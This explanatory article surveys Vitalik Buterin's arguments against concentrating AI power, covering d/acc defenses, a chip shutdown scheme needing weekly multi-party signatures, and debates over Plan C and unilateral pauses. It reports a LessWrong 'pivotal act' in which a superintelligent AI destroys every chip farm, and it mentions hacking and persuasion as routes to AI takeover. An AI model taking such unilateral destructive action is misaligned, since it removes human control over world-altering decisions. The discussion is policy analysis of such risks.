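# Vitalik Buterin's warning against concentrating AI power in governments or companies

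## What Buterin said about governments, companies and AI

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-born programmer and essayist who co-created Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of payments and small programs that many computers around the world keep jointly, so that no company or state owns it. Through Ethereum, he has long worked on keeping a large system running without anyone in charge, and since 2023 he has applied that experience to artificial intelligence. He argues that anyone who controls much stronger AI than everyone else, including a company or a government, could rule unchecked, and that many plans for making AI safe would give someone that power.

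The leading AI companies are trying to build ever more capable systems, and many researchers expect this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Some people mainly fear that nobody will be able to control such a system and that it will kill or displace humanity. Others worry more about concentration of power, where one government, company or small group can impose its will and nobody can check or remove it. The obvious remedies for the first danger (license the builders, track the chips, put the whole effort under one international body) give somebody more power, which makes the second danger worse. Most of Buterin's writing on AI is about this tradeoff.

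### The essay of November 2023

Two events in the autumn of 2023 prompted Buterin to write. In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a defense of technology and markets against those who would slow them. It suited effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement then growing online whose members hold that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible with little steering. Their opponents thought AI might end humanity. Many came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In November much the same quarrel surfaced at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days after employees threatened to leave.

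Buterin (2023) discussed both events in *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November. He illustrated the dispute with three pictures of a traveler on a road. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and ruin ahead. Accelerationists see a bear behind them and a sunlit castle ahead. In Buterin's own version the bear is still there, but the road forks, and only one branch leads to the castle.

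Buterin agrees with much of the accelerationists' case. On his chart of life expectancy over the past century, the two world wars appear as dips in a rising line, and he thinks that delaying useful inventions by even ten years would do great harm. But he disagrees with the accelerationists about AI. He considers it a new kind of mind that may surpass the human one, unlike the printing press or the telephone, and he worries about what it could do for people who already hold power.

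Buterin used OpenAI as his example. The company had placed a nonprofit board above its investors so that the board could stop it from doing something catastrophic. Buterin thought the intention was good but called the result an "abject failure", because five unaccountable people had made the key decisions based on secret information and would not explain themselves. Fortune (2023) highlighted this passage. He thought many plans for saving the world similarly rely on giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping that they use it wisely.

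As an alternative, Buterin proposed d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralized, democratic, differential) acceleration. The program would speed up technologies that favor defense, decentralization and democracy. It is based on the idea of an offense–defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a given set of technologies compared with protecting against attack. Buterin reasons that people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector.

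Both camps liked the essay. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, said it might be the only thing that Andreessen and a social media account devoted to AI doom had both shared with approval. He invited Buterin to London for an interview, in which Buterin states his political argument most clearly. 80,000 Hours published the interview on 26 July 2024 but recorded it in March, since Buterin mentions that an Ethereum upgrade called Dencun is a week away, and Dencun went live in the middle of that month. The betting odds he gives for the next American president, 52 percent for Donald Trump and 35 percent for Joe Biden, also date from March, and Biden had left the race before the episode came out.

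### From surveillance to a ruler nobody can remove

Buterin takes two possible AI catastrophes seriously. When Wiblin asked him for the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, he said maybe 9 percent, maybe 8, down from about 10 a year earlier. He lowered his estimate mainly because AI seemed to him to have advanced less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the previous twelve months. He gave no probability for the other catastrophe, a world dictatorship that runs on AI, but he warned that anyone who tries to make AI safe by putting all the power into one organization is creating "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". Wiblin ranked AI out of control first and AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. Buterin did not rank them or say which he thinks is more likely.

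Buterin cited Russia as evidence that AI already helps rulers. He said police there let a protest go ahead, use facial recognition on the footage to work out who took part and who led, and then knock on people's doors at two in the morning, days or months later. He believed Russian forces had done much the same in the parts of Ukraine they occupied in March 2022. This is a good example of AI making repression easier and less visible. But the Russian state had police and prisons long before it had the cameras, and a government that can track down protesters is still some way from being impossible to remove.

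In his 2023 essay, Buterin draws on a Chinese proverb, "The sky is high and the emperor is far away." Even a despot could not be everywhere or attend to everything, and had to work through local officials who altered the orders as they passed them on, so some practical freedom survived. Modern transport shrank the distances, and Buterin partly attributes the totalitarian empires of the 1940s to that. The ruler's attention was still limited, but software that can watch every camera and interpret what it collects may remove that limit too.

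Soldiers and border guards sometimes refuse orders. Buterin credits people who did so with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust. A robot army would have no people in it to refuse. If surveillance also reached every remote place where a regime's opponents might once have regrouped, the regime could stay "locked in" forever.

This argument has to rest on how such a regime would work, since none has existed. It is fairly persuasive about popular revolts and disobedient troops. Buterin says much less about rulers turning on one another, which has ended many dictatorships and which cameras don't obviously prevent.

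Under the mechanism Buterin described, the ruler need not be a state. In the essay, he observed that OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500, "or even a 5-person board", keep a whole country under control. In the interview, he told Wiblin that many of the naive paths on which people "keep doing AI the way we do it" end in totalitarianism, and so do the paths on which a government nationalizes AI.

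His remarks elsewhere in the conversation partly explain how carrying on as now would lead to that outcome. OpenAI began as an open, nonprofit counterweight to Google, and he says AI firms that promise to win the race on everyone's behalf turn within about five years into closed organizations that push dangerous capabilities forward. He also doubts that many rival AIs would stay equally capable for long, so one firm might end up far ahead of the rest. But a company has no police, and he never explains whether the winning firm would push the state aside, capture it, or have its AI taken away by officials who then become the danger themselves. His warning about companies is therefore less developed than his warning about governments, even though he treats both as leading to the same outcome.

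### Whose government?

Buterin asks people who may not mind their own government being in charge, because they trust it, to imagine having to "roll the dice and pick a random major government" and let it take over everything. It could be the American, Russian or Chinese government. Even if it were the American one, nobody in March 2024 could say who would be running it a year later, which is why he brought up the betting odds.

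Buterin's point with the dice was about consent. A plan for a single authority has to win over people in every country, and most of them would be accepting another country's government. The dice are a poor forecast, as an American official could fairly object, because some countries are much more likely than others to build the strongest AI. He pointed out that states ban American technology partly because they would like to do the spying themselves and partly because they fear that the United States will spy on them, and that the fear is often what wins over the public. On this view, distrust of authority drives about half of geopolitics and is not confined to American libertarians. He also wrote in the essay that enthusiasts for American military technology are betting on their government's future morals as well as its present ones.

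Wiblin suspected that this was the real disagreement behind arguments over technical AI risk. He was inclined to trust authorities because those he grew up under in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s made mistakes but meant no harm. Buterin replied that he was from "Mother Russia".

To see how many people shared this distrust, Buterin ran informal polls on social media in November 2023. He asked his followers to suppose that AI was too dangerous to release to everyone, and to choose between giving one body a monopoly with a ten-year head start and delaying the technology ten years for everyone. He asked about each of three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body) on three platforms. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

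Buterin admitted that each poll was small but thought the uniform results made up for it, which they do only in part. If every poll were a coin toss, nine wins out of nine would come up once in 512 tries, so bias is a better explanation than luck. The people who answered had chosen to follow the co-founder of a project meant to do without central authorities, and asking the same sort of crowd nine times doesn't cancel out its leanings. They also couldn't pick "neither", since the question was worded as if somebody must restrict the technology. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal", which seems about right. The comment is of some interest because Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that might end up as the monopolist. The polls do support a narrow point that Buterin drew from them, that people who campaign for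 AI regulation can't assume the public will trust whichever body they propose. They aren't evidence that a monopoly would become tyrannical, and they don't commit Buterin to the delay that his followers preferred. He was surprised at the size of the vote, and wondered whether people had forgotten how much they would lose in ten years without a useful technology.

### The lever

Someone would have to enforce a ten-year delay, and the polls did not cover who that would be. Wiblin had suggested that the two camps differed only over the order in which to invent things. Buterin answered that if he had to argue that the disagreement was deep, he would point to the machinery needed to enforce a delay.

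An AI one step short of the kind that kills everyone would be worth trillions of dollars to a company and might let a country take over the world. Anyone trying to stop people from building it would need enough power to overcome that temptation everywhere, which Buterin thought probably called for something close to a global government. Enforcement would also get harder over time, because computers keep improving and in the long run even a laptop could run a superintelligence. He had already said in the essay that full enforcement would take a world government able to find and stop every small group working on its own machines.

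Once a body has the power to halt superintelligence research, he said, people will fight to control it for causes they had before AI came along. For example, he would like to see humans raise their own intelligence, including by genetic engineering, but plenty of people would like to forbid that, and such a body could do it for them. In the most extreme case, he imagined a world government that enforces an end to economic growth.

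Buterin made this point tentatively, partly as a question about whether "that slippery slope" exists. Earlier in the same conversation, he had given the best evidence against it. States built some quite intrusive arrangements to control nuclear weapons, and those arrangements have stayed limited to nuclear weapons, which he said worked out "really well". He attributes this to the bright line between what the rules covered and what they did not, and says nobody has found an equally bright line for AI. So even Buterin does not treat the slope as inevitable, and much depends on whether someone can draw such a line for AI.

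### What he did not say

Buterin fears both government and corporate power over AI. The language of fearing government echoes the podcast episode's title, which 80,000 Hours wrote and which ends with the words "when you fear government". Saying that he fears the two equally is a fair paraphrase if it means that both can lead to the same outcome, but he never compared how much he fears each.

In his interview with Wiblin, Buterin said he was "totally open to the possibility" that some sectors would have to slow down over the next decade, and that people should assume neither that this will happen nor that it won't. He hoped that consulting people with very different opinions might reveal ways, acceptable to all of them, to slow the most dangerous work. He repeatedly asked Wiblin's side what the time gained by a pause would be used for. Other summaries go further than he did. According to the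 abstract in one online bibliography, which lists the episode as Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he "rejects the view that AI should be slowed down or paused".

He did not reject regulation either. One of his suggestions was to exempt any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware, which in practice means the smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Such an exemption only makes sense if rules apply to other models, in this case frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. In the essay he had even wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing, since a ban leaves nobody with a monopoly.

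Buterin has kept to this middle position when debating people less sympathetic to it. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast released in April by Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, he debated concentrated power and the steering of AI with Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that in a public debate with Verdon, Buterin did not oppose artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area, but thought it would be safer for it to arrive in eight years than in four.

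### "Balance of Power"

Around the end of 2025, Buterin returned to the subject in his essay "Balance of Power". This time he named three things to fear: Big Government, Big Business and Big Mob (large crowds who act together to force their will on others). He warned that all three are growing stronger at once.

The headline of one widely posted account mentions only one of the three dangers. MEXC's *Ethereum's Vitalik Fears Government Power Over Big Tech*, which the cryptocurrency exchange took from a site called Live Bitcoin News, begins with the statement that Buterin sees the greatest danger in government and not in Big Tech, but lists all three a few lines later. It also gives the essay's length as 240,000 words, which seems implausible because that would make it longer than *Moby-Dick*.

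The rest of the article is mostly about companies. Buterin says automation lets a firm sell to the whole world without revealing how its product works, so rivals learn less from it than they used to. His remedies include taxes on proprietary goods and rules that make dominant firms share what they know. MEXC also reports his complaint that Silicon Valley executives who were libertarians in 2013 now seek state power for themselves. One of the things that alarmed him was that government and Big Tech were merging, though a reader of the headline would think he had sided with one against the other.

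## How Buterin would limit AI risk without a central authority

Buterin's program, d/acc, starts from the idea that geography affects how free a society can be. He told Wiblin that Switzerland kept its unusually free government partly because mountains protected it, including when the Nazis surrounded it. He also cited the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts sea powers with continental ones. An island state that lives by trade can be democratic and open to foreigners, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin wants technology to give the rest of the world the kind of protection that mountains gave Switzerland.

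The examples only loosely fit the claim. The sea protected Britain, but it also carried British soldiers to other countries, whose people did not become freer as a result. Castles are also easy to defend, but the lords who held them rarely ruled democratically. Buterin (2025) recognizes the problem with castles in *d/acc: one year later*, where he asks for defense as in "democratic Switzerland" rather than under feudal lords, so ordinary people need to have the protection themselves.

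The same essay explains each part of the program by describing what happens without it. If people spread technology around without favoring defense, everyone is open to attack until somebody poses as the protector and keeps power permanently. If they favor defense but let a central authority run it, that authority may itself be the problem. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. If they try to stop technology, whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin had already written in 2023 that people must choose technology's direction, because "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to the right one.

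### Staying alive

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four fields. Physical resilience protects people from large-scale disasters such as war, and biodefense protects them from germs. Cyberdefense protects computers, and information defense protects people from scams and falsehoods.

Buterin is wary of weapons as a means of physical defense, although he noted that Ukraine, without a navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Someone who takes up military technology because of Ukraine may find a year later that public attention has moved to the war in Gaza. He prefers technologies that keep people alive when supplies stop, and says that broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a serious nuclear war. He would like every village to have its own solar power and produce more of its own food. His model is Starlink, a satellite internet service that needs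 little equipment on the ground. It is an odd choice for a plan to avoid central authority, because one company runs it and can switch it off.

His most detailed example is about biodefense. He asked Wiblin to imagine that someone releases an airborne virus that kills 45 percent of the people it infects, takes a long time to cause symptoms and has a reproduction number of 18. At that number, which is about as high as measles gets, each infected person infects an average of 18 others when nobody is immune. He said that today such a virus would reach every major city before anyone had thought about how to respond.

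In his happier version, laboratories routinely check sewage for unusual pathogens, and volunteers and officials search social media for jumps in the number of people feeling ill. He thinks this might have caught Covid about a month earlier. If anyone can use the tools, a government also can't hide an outbreak in its own country. But the long incubation period would make the social media searches less effective, because infected people who still feel fine have nothing to report.

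The next defense is clean air. Buterin says that almost all transmission happens indoors, mostly through virus that hangs in the room after someone speaks. Filters or ultraviolet lamps might remove a typical particle in a minute instead of an hour, which he suggests could bring the reproduction number down from 18 to nine or less without anyone changing their behavior. Nine is still very high, but the benefit grows with each round of infection. Starting from one case, the fifth round would produce about 1.9 million new cases at 18 and about 59,000 at nine. To make the outbreak shrink, other measures would have to prevent more than eight of every nine remaining infections.

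Vaccines would have to provide much of that protection. Buterin wants to get from a virus's genetic sequence to a matching vaccine within a few days. He favors nasal vaccines, which people can give themselves and which may block transmission better than the first Covid shots did. Some versions avoid the complicated ingredients that only two or three places can make, so he imagines every village printing its own. Vaccines are the weakest part of his plan. Anyone can already buy an air filter, but nobody has a village vaccine printer, and even a vaccine designed in days needs testing.

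### Hackers and falsehoods

Cyberdefense deals with attacks where any reasonable person would agree on who the attacker is. It already includes encryption and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Buterin is especially keen on zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. For example, if people hide their location or live in countries that the rich world distrusts, many websites make them click on pictures of fire hydrants to show that they aren't bots. These people could instead prove that they hold some government ID without showing whose it is. The proof would give each person one permanent anonymous code, so nobody could pose as a million visitors.

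He also expects AI to help programmers remove bugs. If developers and attackers both have a perfect bug finder, developers can run it before they release their code, leaving attackers nothing to find. This works best for new software, since a lot of old code stays in use for years after someone has found its flaws.

Information defense is harder because people disagree about what is false. Buterin pointed out that some Bitcoin enthusiasts would call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer. He wants to avoid the usual remedy, which is to let some authority decide what is true. His favorite alternative is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, other users rate them, and X shows the highest-scoring notes.

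A plain vote count would let the larger political camp win every time. Community Notes instead fits a statistical model to the whole record of who rated what. The model has two numbers for each note, which Buterin calls helpfulness and polarity, and two for each rater, friendliness and polarity. In simplified form:

predicted rating = rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's polarity × note's polarity)

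Earlier terms account for how favorably a rater treats notes in general and how helpful raters in general find a note. The last term, for partisanship, is positive when the note and rater lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and the left-right split emerges from those numbers without anyone labeling the raters or notes.

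Suppose 80 raters lean right and 20 lean left. All 80 on the right approve of one note and all 20 on the left reject it, while three quarters of each side approve of a second note. The first note has more approvals, 80 to 75. But polarity alone explains its ratings, so its helpfulness is zero and the second note ranks higher.

Buterin looked through the results and thought the system worked. The notes with extreme polarity were partisan attacks. One of the most helpful notes said, as he remembered it, that a picture of a drone show over Mexico City was AI-generated. Another corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had posted that Covid was killing more than 1,000 people a day when that was the monthly figure. That correction suited one side politically, but people on the other side accepted it. However, both camps can share a mistake, and a correct note may never appear if one camp refuses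 to accept it.

By early 2024, critics also complained that some notes during the war in Gaza had appeared a day after the false posts, when people had already made up their minds. Buterin said that X had since made notes faster, and suggested giving more weight to raters whose early votes match the consensus two days later. This would reward raters for being right quickly, but also for guessing what everyone else will think.

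The other complaint was about manipulation, particularly that Russia was using many accounts to get notes about Ukraine taken down. In response, Buterin drew on his work on quadratic funding, which divides a pot of matching money in a way that favors projects with many separate donors. In the original design, two colluding donors who put in a billion dollars could take almost the whole pot. His revised version caps the matching money that any pair of donors can trigger, so an attacker with *k* accounts can take at most a fixed amount times *k*². He hoped researchers would work out similar limits for systems like Community Notes, which is not yet close to having them.

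### Who pays, and for what

One of the two main criticisms Buterin hears is that nobody will pay for all this, because companies want profit and governments are short of money and thinking about the next election. He told Wiblin that governments still weren't taking many biodefense measures that need "zero authoritarianism" and at most $5 billion of government money.

Buterin's own contribution was partly accidental. In 2021 he was given a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu and passed much of it to an Indian Covid relief group. He expected the group to get at most $25 million for it, but it got about $470 million. Part of that went to Balvi, which supports open-source work on masks, air filtering and early detection. Investors have shown some interest too. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, launched a program for defensive companies that covers living expenses for 12 weeks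 and includes an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin admitted that d/acc is inherently hard to fund, because it is harder to make money from something you don't control. He wants better ways to fund work that benefits everyone. One is his own proposal, deep funding, which may be a good way to divide money but doesn't raise any. Jurors compare two projects at a time, since people are bad at judging value in the abstract. (In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000.) Competing AI models then extend these judgments to thousands of other projects, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight.

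Another worry is that companies will call whatever they are already doing defensive. Buterin has seen this happen in Ethereum, where he said that people respond to a recommendation in his blog posts by changing about 10 percent of what they do and describing the other 90 percent differently. He replied that any ideology has this problem and that good ideas need "teeth", in the hands of people who care about the goal. This reply mostly concedes the point, and it fits poorly with a program meant to work without anyone in charge.

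### Rules that are hard to abuse

Buterin does want some enforceable laws, but with as little discretion for officials as possible. The clearest example is his exemption for models that run on consumer hardware. People like open models because they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own needs and know that no company will change or withdraw it. Those advantages, he argued, mostly disappear once a model is too large to run at home, so regulators could leave small models alone and still cover the dangerous ones. He said that British officials had liked the idea of regulating by scale, though the leading AI companies would like it less.

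He also wants rules clear enough that a hobbyist can know without hiring a lawyer that the government won't come after them. People should also be able to trust that a safety agency won't start enforcing one side's views in the culture war, so he would keep the scope of AI safety narrow. He compared this approach to the United Nations, which countries were willing to join partly because it was weak and did not try to settle every human rights question. As an example of what to avoid, he cited Google's Gemini, which had recently produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from 1943.

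Finally, he saw merit in the British government's approach of learning to evaluate models before regulating them much. A government that acts too early makes enemies and loses credibility by raising false alarms. Learning to evaluate models first helps it act well when it has to. This approach assumes there will be a warning in time, and Buterin conceded that nobody knows whether there will be.

Clear thresholds go out of date, however. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million for modified versions of existing ones. Buterin disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source, because few open models were that expensive. But he came to think the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, and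 with newer models such as OpenAI's o1, costs were shifting from training toward use.

Later state laws still regulate by size. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. Both laws spare hobbyists, as Buterin wanted, but they rely on training compute and the developer's revenue, while his exemption depends on where the model can run. A developer with low revenue would escape the heavier duties even if its model were dangerous, and the training threshold may become as outdated as the one in SB-1047.

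### If there are only five years

The second main criticism is that defenses take decades, while superintelligence may be five years away. In 2024 Buterin answered that his own guesses ranged from five to 500 years, so some people should prepare for each possibility. He added that even a short delay needs a purpose. By January 2025 he was calling the criticism the most compelling argument against his original essay, which had offered no specific way to slow anything down.

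The concern that there is too little time to build defences has only become stronger. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, Buterin (2026) remarks that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and that AI is now proving the Riemann hypothesis. (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", advice to worried employees of AI companies.) He describes the view that superintelligence could be capable of destroying the world within three years as one of two main schools of thought, but does not commit to it. Three years is long enough to install filters in many buildings, but probably not to give every village a vaccine printer.

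In his 2025 essay, Buterin proposes two ways to limit AI risk. The milder one is legal liability, which lets people sue over the harm AI does. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI is used for, and because this would push developers toward tools that keep checking what the user wants. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that build AI and those that offer it as a service. He describes this as a tax on control, under which people who keep control of what they build must use some of that control for the public's purposes.

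More unusually, Buterin suggests making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory or data center would then have a strong reason to secure its machines, and calling its old security "defensive" would not help it in court. But this would mean suing the victims of a break-in. Liability also has two larger gaps. Nobody can sue after humanity is extinct, so the rule has to work by making people fear being sued over smaller disasters. It also does not stop militaries, as Buterin points out. He thinks they are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

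### A brake nobody can aim

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would build an emergency mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He believes that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The mechanism is also his best answer to his own fear that people would seize any means of stopping AI and use it for something else.

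Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into all industrial AI hardware. The chip would let the hardware run only if it received three new digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. If any of them refused to sign, the hardware would stop.

Because the signatures do not name a machine, the same three would unlock every machine in the world. The signers therefore couldn't keep an ally's data centers running while they shut down a rival's, and a government couldn't quietly exempt its army, as it can with a law. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would prevent the signers from passing them privately to a friend. Inspectors would check hardware at random. Buterin would leave consumer devices out, and he thinks the nuisance of going online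 every week for a signature would discourage anyone from extending the rule to them later.

This scheme takes away the power to choose who may use AI, but it lets each of the three bodies block everyone's use. One of them could threaten to withhold its signature to get something unrelated. Withholding it would shut off AI for the body's friends as well as its enemies, which is a real deterrent, though perhaps not to a body whose friends have little AI. The scheme also requires every major chipmaker to take part and someone to deal with the hardware already in use. So Buterin still needs a good deal of international agreement, even if the scheme needs no central authority afterward.

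Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, a proposal to let either China or the United States halt data-center chips at any time. That also gives each party a veto, but both are military powers, while Buterin wants at least one signer to be neither an army nor close to one.

In November 2026, while arguing against Alexander's idea of letting safety-minded companies build superintelligence first, Buterin suggested applying a similar principle to the models themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he proposed a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions. A model needs its weights to work, so a government that seized the part in its territory would not have a working copy. Dividing the weights would not stop a country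 from training another model, and whoever trained the first one might have kept a complete copy.

### What the time is for

Buterin calls both liability and the brake stopgaps. He thinks AI that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and the brake wouldn't apply to laptops. He would use the time to build defenses against hacking, engineered plagues and persuasion, the ways an AI might take over.

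In the longer run, Buterin hopes that humans will merge with AI. People would first work more closely with AI tools, then connect their brains to computers, and eventually upload their minds. He fears that otherwise even a safe superintelligence would leave humans as its pets. Wiblin doubted that the merger would come in time or that it would last. He said that if you wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, you wouldn't build an airplane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Buterin replied that flight is an easy task to specify, whereas intelligence evolved largely for dealing with other people. He added that developers already build AI around humans in a sense, by training it on text and video that humans made.

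The reply explains why human minds might be useful at the start, but it doesn't show that a hybrid could keep up once AI no longer needs the human part. Buterin accepted that competition might eventually favor minds that are less and less conscious. He said that in such a world he might well leave on a spacecraft at 99 percent of the speed of light.

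## The case for central control or a trusted company in the lead

Wiblin told Buterin that none of the people he knew who supported giving one authority control of AI, himself included, had ever hoped to centralize it. They had concluded that a world where many people hold very powerful AI would be unstable and end in massive misuse, so central control was the only option left. Scott Alexander would rather help the most careful companies stay ahead. Guillaume Verdon thinks AI should advance as fast as possible.

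### A single authority

Buterin set out the case for central control in the interview. If five countries and giant companies all believe that whoever builds superintelligence first can take over the world, each has a reason to hurry and take risks. Since none of them trusts the others, any sign that one is speeding up makes the rest speed up too. A single authority would have no rivals to race, and it could shut down its AI if the system turned out to be dangerous. Five rivals would all have to stop, and any one that carried on could hope to win. In the most ambitious version, the authority becomes an "AI world government" that enforces peace.

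Wiblin suggested another benefit that might appeal to skeptics: a central authority could relieve some of the pressure on countries to rush AI into their armed forces for fear of falling behind. Buterin agreed that the military use of AI was already leading in a bad direction. But the benefit depends on who runs the authority, because China would probably arm faster if the United States ran it.

Wiblin thought that central control might be the "lesser of two evils", although he was open to persuasion. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at around 10 percent, and at that level some loss of freedom might be acceptable in exchange for safety. This would have been a strong argument for most of history, because people could eventually get rid of a bad government but couldn't undo extinction. Buterin answers that people might never get rid of a government that controls AI. A permanent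 tyranny could still be better than extinction, but the choice then depends on how likely each is.

Buterin also doubted that people would accept another country's government in this role, or that its power would stay limited to AI. Wiblin asked whether someone could create a new body that people would hate less, since proposals usually name the American government only because it already exists and might be able to do the job. Buterin called this "a challenging one" and wondered how he would approach it. Ten months later he had a better answer, a plan for chips that need weekly signatures from three international bodies. This would allow the chips to be shut off without putting a single body in charge. It would do less about the race, which could resume as soon as the hardware came back on.

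### The pivotal act

Buterin also described a milder idea, called a "pivotal act", from LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated the dangers of AI. Someone would build a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to do one thing that makes the world much easier to defend, and the AI would then stop and disappear. Buterin's example was an AI that completes the whole d/acc program and burns "every chip farm", giving humanity a couple more decades to solve the remaining problems. The basic structure of the world would stay the same.

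This idea appeals because the AI has to behave well for only one job. Building such an AI may be much easier than building one fit to govern forever, and people who could never agree on a permanent ruler might agree on one act. The idea would also lead to roughly the world Buterin wants, though he described the idea without endorsing it or arguing against it.

A pivotal act, such as using an AI to destroy every large data center on Earth, has serious problems. An AI that can do this could do many other things, so its builders would have to be sure of it before switching it on. Countries that own data centers would probably treat their destruction as an act of war. Until the AI shuts down, its builders would also have the unchecked power that Buterin fears, and they would have to resist giving it a second task. A lot therefore depends on who the builders are, which the idea of a pivotal act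 doesn't settle.

### Plan C

Alexander would want the companies in the lead to be the ones that worry most about safety. In the autumn of 2026 he published "Against SURA", a post criticizing people who he thought were damaging those companies' chances. SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is his label for their view. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, which covers companies, employees and countries that take alignment (getting AI to act on human values) seriously. Under it, such companies must stop even if they expect their rivals to carry on. Their employees should quit, including safety researchers and those who think their company is morally better than its competitors. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever China or anyone else does.

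Alexander would much prefer a mutual pause that includes governments. He uses "Plan A" for any plan that works toward one, not only the Chinese-American chip agreement. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and that a large share of humanity's chances therefore rests on the fallback, Plan C. In Plan C, the safety-minded companies get ahead, pause together when AI becomes really dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe.

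For example, if the careful companies are six months ahead of the nearest careless one, they can pause for almost six months without anyone overtaking them. If they had left the race years earlier, as SURA demands, the first superintelligence would come from a company that never intended to pause.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if you believe some combination of four things: alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; racing is wrong whatever its results; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. The lost time is a problem for Plan C, because the careful companies have to build more capable AI sooner to get six months ahead. If their efforts, and their rivals' efforts to catch up, bring dangerous AI forward by a year, the world loses more time than it gains from the pause.

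Mowshowitz finds the post confused but agrees with its central point that a pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that much of the hope therefore rests on Plan C. He agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it. But he thinks a reasonable version, adopted by some people, would probably help even Plan C, though he is unsure.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander ignored the best kind of unilateral pause. A company could stop its research into more capable AI, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move people to alignment and products. If nobody else paused, it would resume training. The company would lose some of its lead, but far less than if it quit the race. Irving doubts that it is any easier to get a company to promise to stop if the others do, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about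 what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do.

### "We are the good guys"

On 28 November, Buterin replied to Alexander in "Contra Scott on SURA", saying he had only medium confidence in his argument. Buterin had considered Alexander one of his top five heroes since he was a teenager, and he based much of the reply on essays Alexander wrote in the 2010s.

In one of them, Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for heroes and villains, while logical debate is asymmetric because, in good conditions, it favors the side that is right. People who use only symmetric weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence". Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test. He reduces it to the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. He compares it with a post by Suhail, an American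 technology entrepreneur, which he finds "openly domineering and jingoistic". He says Alexander's version is much more thoughtful, but that the two plans are nearly the same in practice. A Chinese company could use the same reasoning about itself, and so could any American company that distrusts the others.

Sincerity on all sides doesn't help. Buterin asks whether the average conflict might be between two sides that both have good reason to think they are right. He mentions the wars between Catholics and Protestants, and the quarrel among users over the size of Bitcoin's transaction blocks. In such a conflict, people who show no mercy because they are sure they are right could ruin the world.

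According to EconoTimes, Buterin expects a race if several laboratories adopt Plan C, which is meant to protect the public. Each could see faster development or weaker safeguards at a competitor as a threat. Pressure to keep the lead would encourage secrecy and shrink the group of people each laboratory trusts. He thinks AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area have already made a similar shift, from a "large-coalition" to a "small-coalition" way of thinking.

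He also doubts that the winners would share much with the rest of the world. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argued that national plans to share AI wealth could mainly benefit citizens of the company's home country, while most people elsewhere would have no legal claim to it. This is partly why he sympathizes with developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere. Published weights reduce closed companies' advantage and give more people defensive tools, but they also give attackers tools and shorten the lead that Plan C needs for its pause.

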